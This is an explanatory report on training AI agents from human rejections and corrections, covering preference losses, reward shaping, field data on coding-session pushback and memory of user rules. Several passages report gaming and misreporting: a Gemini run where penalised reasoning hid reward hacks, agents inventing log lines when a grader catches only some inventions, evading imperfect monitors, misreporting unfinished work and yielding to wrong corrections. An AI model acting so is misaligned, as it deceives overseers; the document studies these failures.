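The constant β controls how strongly a given difference affects the loss. Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, the accepted answer's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 2. The difference is 3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554.

If the two log-probabilities change by −1 and −4 instead, the difference is still 3 and the loss is again 0.554. But now the accepted answer has also become less likely. To see what this could mean for the shop's agent, suppose that it names the certificate with probability 0.2 and the pool with probability 0.4, and that the engineer accepts the certificate and rejects the pool:

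| | Certificate (accepted) | Pool (rejected) | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Changes of +1 and −2 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.554 |
| Changes of −1 and −4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.554 |

With changes of −1 and −4, the agent would nearly always give some other answer, which nobody has reviewed and which might also be made up. Both answers can become less likely because the same weights produce them, so an update that lowers the probability of the pool diagnosis can also lower that of a similarly worded diagnosis that names the certificate.

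One common remedy is to add the ordinary imitation loss for the accepted answer, multiplied by a small constant. With a constant of 0.1, the total loss is 0.854 before training, 0.615 after changes of +1 and −2, and 0.815 after changes of −1 and −4. Training would then move toward the outcome in which the certificate becomes more likely.

A stricter variant, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty inside the brackets whenever the accepted answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

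L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ·max(0, −Δ⁺)))

With λ at 5, changes of +1 and −2 still give a loss of 0.554. Changes of −1 and −4 now give 0.798, which is higher than the loss without training.

Both remedies protect the accepted answer even when it is false. If an inexperienced reviewer accepted the capacity explanation in Palcuie's cache incidents, the remedies would make that error more persistent. The accepted answer should also rest on what the agent could see. If the agent could not read the certificate's expiry date, an accepted answer that names the certificate would teach it to state a cause without evidence. A better answer would report that the logs contain no timeout and suggest that someone check the certificate.

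### Rewarding commands that work

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an accepted answer. The model attempts the same task several times, and each run receives a reward R. Training makes runs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage:

A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group in which every run fails has no differences to learn from. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang and colleagues add a second signal, the share of an agent's tool calls that were valid. A call is valid if the tool could execute it. Their method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS), computes one advantage for success and another for valid calls, then mixes them:

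A = (1 − λ)·A_success + λ·A_valid

Suppose four runs all fail, but 90% of the calls are valid in two of them and only 50% in the other two. The success advantage is zero for all four. The advantage for valid calls is about +0.87 for the two runs with more valid calls and −0.87 for the other two. With λ at 0.5, the runs with more valid calls get an overall advantage of 0.43, so training favours them.

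Having found that failed turns left in the context lower an agent's success rate, the team hoped that training would keep them from arising. They tested TFAS on household tasks in a text game, competition mathematics with a Python interpreter, and questions about charts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model and task | Untrained | Success reward only | Valid calls added to the reward | TFAS |
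|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, household | 17.9 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, household | 31.4 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 47.9 | 50.4 | 52.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 51.3 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, charts | 42.4 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, charts | 48.8 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 52.9 |

TFAS did best in every row. Adding valid calls directly to the success reward used the same information but helped less. Wang and colleagues explain that the balance between the two signals then shifts from task to task, depending on how much each varies within a group.

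The largest gain was on household tasks, from 31.2% to 41.2%, but the baseline there, training with a success reward, had not improved the untrained model at all. In mathematics, where the baseline had improved the model, the gains were 3.3 and 4.3 points. These smaller gains may better indicate how much a working training system would gain.

Wang and colleagues link the improvement to fewer errors in the context. For Qwen3-8B on household tasks, failed actions and their error messages made up 8.7% of the average run with the success reward alone and 2.8% with TFAS. Across the six rows, larger reductions in errors went with larger gains. But fewer errors are probably not the whole explanation. Among runs without errors, the success rate rose from about 33% with the success reward to about 39% with TFAS, calculated from the published figures. Among runs with at least one error, it rose from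 21.0% to 52.4%, so the agent also became much better at recovering from errors.

TFAS is weak for diagnosis because it would count even the needless restart in the connection-pool case as valid. Every token in a run also shares the same advantage, so if all the commands in a run worked, their validity would raise the advantage of an invented log line too. An agent could also raise its score by adding harmless commands, since nine directory listings and one failed query would score 90%. Combining TFAS with the success reward limits this, and on one of the chart tasks accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues gave valid calls too much weight.

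### Learning from what users write next

In the experiments above, a test, a program or another model decided what counted as a failure. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on the messages that people wrote after receiving an answer. They took 14,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from the public collection WildChat, which gave about 50,000 answers, each paired with the user's next message. Some of these messages are complaints or corrections, and others just continue the conversation.

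For every token of the original answer, the method computes the probability twice, once normally and once with the user's next message added to the prompt:

A = log [p(token | conversation and next message) / p(token | conversation)]

Training makes tokens with a negative A less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model says yes but adds a remark, and the user complains. Once the complaint is in the context, "yes" is still likely but the remark is not, so training penalises only the extra words. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the token's A is −2.3.

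The message identifies which part of the answer to change. If the engineer tells the shop's agent that the log line does not exist, the quoted line should become much less likely, while the true statement that orders are failing should stay about as likely as before.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion weights. All four improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality. Qwen3-4B gained the most, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, while the other three gained 0.9 to 2.6 points. On a test of following instructions, the gains were 0.2 to 1.3 points. Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The training used every kind of follow-up, so these results don't isolate the effect of rejections. The conversations were also chats, which lack the long series of actions in an agent's run.

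Other methods use feedback to improve an answer, then train on the improved version. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) has a model rewrite its answers according to users' messages in WildChat. For mathematics, the researchers found no public record of real users correcting a model's reasoning, so they simulated users who pointed out where a mistake was without giving the solution. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to agents that build websites. Gemini 3.8 Flash repairs a site's code using a critique of the site's usability. The researchers then rebuild the original trajectory to include the repairs and fine-tune the original model on the result.

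Rewriting suits websites because the model has the code it needs to repair. Rewriting a diagnosis is riskier. If the engineer's message mentions the certificate, the rewritten answer will probably name it too, even if the agent never saw an expiry date. Training on that answer would reward an unsupported claim that happens to be true.

Unfiltered user messages are also a poor source of labels. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found useful feedback to be sparse and noisy. About 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) tested whether negative feedback leads to a better answer. A stronger model answered the same requests twice, once from scratch and once with the user's feedback. A scoring model rated the answer written with feedback higher in only 44% of comparisons when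 its input included the feedback, and in 9% when it did not.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes a model that suggests edits while a developer types. The model's training reward comes from another language model, and the teams use developers' dismissals of its suggestions to test the trained model. A new model, together with changes to the editor, reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

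In a separate test, the teams left the model unchanged and stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again. Dismissals fell by 22.40%. Users can dismiss a correct edit because it appears at the wrong moment, so a model trained to minimise dismissals might learn to suggest less without becoming more accurate. Likewise, an agent whose proposed causes are often rejected by reviewers could learn to propose only safe, obvious ones.

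### When a penalty removes only the admission

Training on rejections can also teach a model to hide what people reject. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that works only for the examples in the test.

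Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, as measured by the frequency of related terms in the model's reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

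If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 silent. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable Google run, the grader no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. But the affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

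Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes only the direct pressure on it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for finishing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still yields more reward on average, after penalties, training can favour it. Baum argues that training can also favour motivated reasoning, even when the reasoning itself isn't graded.

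The same argument applies to invented evidence. Suppose the shop's agent has found nothing. It scores 0 if it admits this, 1 if it invents a log line and the grader accepts it, and −1 if the grader catches the invention. If the grader catches 30% of inventions, inventing scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, which is more than the agent gets for admitting it found nothing. Raising the penalty to 3 would lower that average to −0.2. But if the agent then learned to word its inventions so that the grader caught only 10% of them, the average would rise to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Baum objects to relying on better monitors because further training can also make the agent better at evading them.

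### What to penalise in a fabricated cause

A team that wants to train an agent not to fabricate causes should therefore base the penalty on something the agent cannot change by rewording. For example, a program can check whether each log line quoted in the final diagnosis appears in an earlier tool result. The team should not penalise a sentence in the reasoning such as "I have found no timeout in the logs, so I am assuming one", because although the assumption is a mistake, admitting it lets a reviewer find it. An honest "I don't know" should receive a higher reward than an unsupported answer, or training will encourage the agent to keep guessing.

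Google's result may not apply here, because the model in that case often wrote about the shortcut it was taking. An agent that confabulates may write nothing about inventing the log line. If so, penalizing it would not remove an admission and might reduce the inventions themselves. The hazard would then be smaller than Google's figures suggest.

An invented quotation is also easier to detect than most shortcuts. But the agent could avoid quotations and write that "the logs suggest connection timeouts", which a text search cannot refute. That would be the closest equivalent of a silent shortcut, because the claim would still be unsupported but there would be no invented quotation to find.

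None of these experiments penalised fabricated causes, so a team would have to run its own test of the effect. It could train one copy of an agent with the quotation check and another without it, then have engineers examine new diagnoses from both for unsupported claims, however they are worded. If invented quotations became rarer but unsupported claims did not, the training would have changed only how the agent presents its guesses.

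## Field data on how people correct agents and what agents retain

Recorded coding sessions show what people refuse in their own work, and what they tell the agent when they do.

### Pushback in real coding sessions

By September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had collected almost 18,000 sessions for SWE-chat from 589 users and more than 700 public code repositories. In the sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

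Baumann and colleagues label three kinds of pushback: corrections, rejections, and failure reports, which tell the agent that its work is broken. Users often gave corrections and failure reports. A message counts as a rejection only if it offers no specific fix. Corrections also include messages such as "on second thought, skip the tests", where the user has changed plans and the agent did nothing wrong.

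A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the messages. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, it correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79% of the time and chose the right category 67% of the time. Two people labelling independently agreed with each other far more often, 94% of the time on pushback and 89% on category. If the model's false alarms and misses roughly cancel out, the overall pushback rate of 45.7% is about right. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if all were misses, about 67%. The split among the three kinds of pushback is even less certain.

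The users also chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company whose tool records them. Sessions in which the user completely abandons the agent's work never enter the collection, so the worst failures are probably missing.

Users often reject an agent's code without saying so in chat. Of the code agents wrote, 59.4% survived into commits (saved versions of a project), and users deleted about 30%. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions and found that in 92 of them the code did not reappear in any form. A log of rejected attempts built only from chat messages would miss many of these deletions.

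Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what developers objected to. They combined 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 from another source, so the two studies partly overlap. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes of pushback, and a second pass checked whether the quoted messages supported each one. That pass threw out almost half of the 29,896 episodes, some because the developer had never shown any dissatisfaction. In a sample of the 16,118 that remained, human reviewers judged 93% to be genuine. An episode can involve several problems:

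| What went wrong, judging by the developer's pushback | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work, for example as finished | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the code or the system | 11.6% |
| It went beyond the task | 10.2% |
| It ran malformed commands | 2.9% |

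Failed hypotheses and fabricated causes would mostly count as misdiagnosis, which accounts for a minority of what people correct. Only 9.3% of the episodes end with a visible resolution, so most logs don't show the right answer. In 91.5% of the visibly resolved episodes, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. The same problems tended to recur in neighbouring sessions on the same project, but that could happen on a difficult project even if the agent remembered every correction.

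Some users include evidence when they report a failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user who rebuilt the program after an agent reported a fix, tried it on a new checkpoint and found it still broken. Another user reported that the automatic build was still failing and offered to move the session to a Windows machine for debugging. Unlike a bare "no", messages like these give a later reader a test and its result. Tone is a poor way to find them, because only about three-quarters of the users' first challenges were labeled "dissatisfied".

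### Why people refuse good work and accept bad work

The best estimate of how often a rejection means an error comes from customer support. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe a system that suggests each next step to a support worker, such as sending a message or opening a form. The worker accepts the suggestion or does something else. Over four days, workers rejected 9,370 suggestions. Annotators sorted these into seven groups, read 100 cases from each and scaled up the results:

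| Reason for the rejection | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The model made an error | 43.2% |
| The suggestion was acceptable | 37.2% |
| The system lacked information or a needed function | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

Workers rejected acceptable suggestions because they wanted a softer tone, preferred to make an optional check first, or followed a different but valid procedure. When they followed a different procedure, the customer had sometimes sent the key facts as an image, which the text-only model could not see. Taste matters most for wording, as workers accepted 91.7% of suggestions to transfer a chat but only 50.8% of suggested messages.

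Borovkov and colleagues then tried two ways of training on the rejections. The first, direct preference optimisation with the worker's own step as the accepted answer, lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 76.0% to 70.0%. The team attributes the drop to noisy labels and to training cases that overrepresented difficult situations and certain types of action. The second method trained the model to imitate the worker's step and ignored the rejected one. When 40,000 such corrections were added to 170,000 ordinary records, accuracy on previously rejected cases rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed. Some of that gain may also come from learning the workers' tastes, because the test counts a step as right only if it matches what the worker did.

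The plain accept-or-reject labels had one good use, which was to predict which suggestions workers would accept. A second model trained on them did this with a precision of 74.7%, compared with 70.8% for the first model's own confidence. A team needs to predict acceptance when it decides which steps to hand to a person, even if acceptance is a weak sign of correctness.

In coding sessions, people also reject untried plans. Claude Code can present a plan before it changes any files, and 14.7% of interrupted turns ended at that point. No one can tell from the log whether the plan would have worked. Developers also cause some misunderstandings by leaving out something important, which Tang and colleagues found in 44.1% of the episodes in which an agent misread a request.

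Acceptance is also an unreliable label. A Stanford database labels each prompt in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected as 1 if the developer accepted the agent's answer and 0 if the developer objected in the next message. A developer who never opened the changed file would count as satisfied. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of what the agents produced, compared with 55.9% when people and agents both wrote code. But these commits also introduced about three times as many possible security weaknesses per line, according to a program that searches for known risky patterns. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher acceptance could come from better code or from less scrutiny.

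### Turning rejections into test cases

The Microsoft tutorial that labels rejected proposals "incorrect" also shows how to turn them into test cases. Each month, its fictional retailer takes 100 rejections that have a stated reason and records the customer's request, the agent's proposal and the right action for each. The retailer runs new agent instructions on all the test cases before deploying them, and does not deploy them if they fail a test case that came from a recent rejection.

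This works well when the reason contains a checkable fact. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent refunds a product's list price of $129.99, and the manager comments that the customer had paid only $79.99. A receipt would confirm the comment, and the same mistake would be easy to recognise in a later test.

The sample code is looser. A rejection passes the filter if the reviewer picked any reason from a menu except "other", even without a comment. The code uses a recorded correction as the expected answer if there is one, and otherwise copies the comment. If the reviewer only picked a menu reason, the expected answer can be empty, and the test would have nothing to compare with the agent's action.

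If 37% of the rejections concerned acceptable proposals, as in the support data, 37 of the 100 monthly cases would be falsely labeled. Microsoft's filter might lower that share, but a reviewer who dislikes a proposal can still pick a reason from a menu. Even one false label could block a better set of instructions. Borovkov and colleagues suggest replacing the two buttons with graded answers, such as "acceptable with minor edits", "incorrect" or "missing verification". A team could then build tests only from the cases marked incorrect and keep the others as notes on style or procedure.

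### When the correction is wrong

People also reject true diagnoses by mistake. As agents become more accurate, these mistakes make up a larger share of the rejections in a log, so the log becomes less reliable unless reviewers improve too. The reviewer from the earlier calculation rejects 90% of false causes and 10% of true ones. If 40 of an agent's 100 diagnoses are true, she rejects 54 false ones and 4 true ones, so 7% of her rejections are mistaken. If 87 are true, she rejects about 12 false ones and 9 true ones, so 43% are mistaken.

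The same arithmetic weakens the case for Microsoft's advice to prioritize rejections where the agent was confident. Microsoft compares a rejected proposal that had a confidence of 0.92 to one at 0.45. If those numbers were accurate probabilities, this reviewer would be wrong in 56% of rejections at 0.92 and 8% at 0.45. Rejections of confident proposals are still worth examining, because either the agent or the reviewer has made a surprising mistake, but someone should find out which of them was wrong before the case becomes a test.

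An agent that accepts a mistaken correction makes the error harder to find. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how language models respond to users' factual errors. According to its subtitle, these responses are ambiguous and ineffective. The study separates explicit pushback, such as "that is false", from indirect pushback, such as "possibly an oversimplification" or "needs a minor adjustment", and also marks praise and confirmation. Someone reading a log could easily mistake "needs a minor adjustment" for agreement.

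That study concerns errors in what users write, which is not quite the same as an agent abandoning a true answer it has already given. The field data can't show how often agents abandon true answers either, because Baumann and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both start from the user's reaction, and neither dataset has a label for whether the user was right.

When an agent gives in to a reviewer's correction, a reader of the log may mistake its agreement for independent evidence that the reviewer is right. Suppose the agent agrees with 95% of right corrections and 95% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its agreement then doesn't change the probability that a correction is right.

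In a variant of the connection-pool case, the pool really has run out, and the agent correctly reports that 100 of 100 connections are in use. The engineer misreads her dashboard and tells the agent that the pool is fine and the certificate must be at fault. The agent apologises and agrees. She installs a new certificate and restarts the service. The restart frees the connections, and the errors stop. In the log, the engineer rejects the true cause, the agent agrees and the new certificate appears to fix the problem, so the connection count is the only evidence that the pool had run out.

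A correction about a cause is therefore another claim to check. Here the engineer could have read the old certificate's expiry date.

### How a correction becomes a lasting rule

Corrections about how to work are easier to store, because the user has the final say on what she wants. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, first tested whether agents follow such corrections when they have access to them. They took 32 long transcripts, all from one user's work over about two months, and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with something the user had corrected. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. None of the tasks mentioned the preference. Six models attempted them under five conditions:

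| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a defined scope and checks during the work | 70.1% |

Even with all the rules in view, the agents missed almost half the checks. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Choosing the relevant rules for them did not help. The comparison with Mem0 is less clear, because people wrote the text rules by hand while Mem0 produced its memories automatically. All the figures also reflect one person's preferences.

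The full system, TellOnce, creates its rules from conversation and leaves the model's weights alone. It works in five stages:

1. A language model looks for a possible correction in the user's latest message. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant, but any rule must rest on the user's own words.
2. It decides whether the request should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project.
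3. It compares the request with the existing rules, then keeps, revises, replaces or adds one. Each rule includes its scope, conditions and exceptions.
4. It writes a check if it can. A program can test a word limit, for example, while a language model has to judge whether a comment still explains the code. The system tries the check on three to nine invented cases, and a separate model call labels those cases without seeing the expected answers. The check goes into use only if all the answers match. A clear rule without a reliable check stays as advice, and an unclear one stays inactive.
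5. In later tasks, the system selects the rules that apply and checks the agent's actions, files and replies. It can block an action or ask for a revision, up to three times per user message.

One example is a rule to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. The check fails if the agent keeps a workaround but deletes the reason for it, and passes if the agent only rewords the reason. Without a record of the original comment, the result is "unknown", which does not count as passing.

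A later correction can revise an existing rule instead of adding one that contradicts it. If a user who once asked for short answers writes "from now on, be more detailed", the system revises the rule, but it leaves the rule unchanged if she writes "be detailed this time". In a test on 16 real corrections, the system chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, and both the right kind of update and the right existing rule in 13. When the collection grew from 47 rules to 497, the share of rules applicable to a task that the system found fell from 93% to 80%.

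TellOnce instructs the agent not to treat learned rules as factual evidence about the task. A rule such as "Quote a log line only after finding it" would suit the system, because it prescribes a way of working and a program can check it. A factual claim such as "The connection pool is not the cause" would be unsuitable, and it could do lasting harm if it became a rule, because the system removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it.

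Palcuie had to give Claude the same correction six or seven times. It could become a suitable rule if someone rephrased it as "Count the active users before recommending more servers." That wording does not include the cause of the outage, and a reader can check the trajectory to see whether the agent followed the rule. Zhou and colleagues did not test their system on fault diagnosis.

### What the rules changed on new tasks

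Zhou and colleagues then let agents learn from simulated users and tested them on new tasks without further corrections. Some tasks came from ClawArena, in which an agent answers a long series of questions about a set of files that changes over time. The others were travel plans from the MemoryArena benchmark. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences, averaged over three simulated users. PGMem was the strongest existing memory system in the comparison.

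| Model and tasks | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

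The full system did best in every row, although its lead over PGMem with Sol on travel plans is smaller than the variation between users. For the two GPT models, written rules alone account for most of the improvement over no memory. Selecting and checking the rules then cut violations by another 17 to 20 percentage points on ClawArena, but by only 3 to 4 on travel plans. The checks helped Haiku most on ClawArena, where it largely ignored the same rules when they were given as plain text.

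The agents did not get better at the tasks themselves. An agent can follow every preference about how to present an answer and still get the answer wrong. TellOnce's task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing method's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

In a further experiment, TellOnce learned from feedback meant to improve the work itself. A simulated user clarified requirements and pointed out problems in 60 coding tasks, and Zhou and colleagues then tested TellOnce on 49 others. Before any new feedback, the stored rules raised Luna's quality score by 1.8 points, to 38.2, and Sol's by 1.6 points, to 38.6. After a full conversation about the new task, Luna scored 58.2 with the rules and 57.6 without them, while Sol scored 68.2 with them and 62.8 without. The gains were small except for Sol's after the full conversation, and the only comparison was with an agent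 that had no memory of earlier tasks.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

All these results on new tasks depend on simulated users. Zhou and colleagues tested their simulation on 790 moments from five AI researchers' sessions. The simulated user made a correction in 95% of the cases where the researcher had made one, and made none in 94% of the cases where the researcher had not. But its correction matched the researcher's actual preference only 67% of the time, so in the other third of cases an agent would have learned a different lesson from the simulated user than from the real one.

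*SWE-WhatIf* tests a simulation of one user in one session. A model lists, from a recording of the session, what the user wanted, what made a result acceptable and what led to each request. The simulated user then judges a new agent's work against that list and replies in the real user's style. A language model rated how closely these replies resembled the real ones in content and style. Across 89 recorded sessions, single replies averaged 53.2 out of 100. The average fell to 44.9 for three replies in a row, because each reply builds on the simulation's earlier ones. A rival simulation scored lower, at 51.3 and 40.4, even though it had the user's later messages word for word.

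A second test compared two agents on the same tasks, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and a careful one that avoided them. A good simulated user should make things easier for the careful agent. The careful agent did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, with 14 ties, so the simulation captures part of what the users cared about. The simulated user's most common mistake was to ask for extra work the real user had never requested, which happened in 52% of runs. Sixteen developers also read simulations of themselves and marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

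The simulation has two weaknesses that matter for invented evidence. It assumes that the real user accepted whatever they did not object to, so it treats any invention the user overlooked as acceptable. It also doesn't react to behaviour that the recording gives no guidance on. If a new agent invented a different log line from the one in the recording, the simulated user might let it pass, and the agent would get credit for needing fewer corrections.
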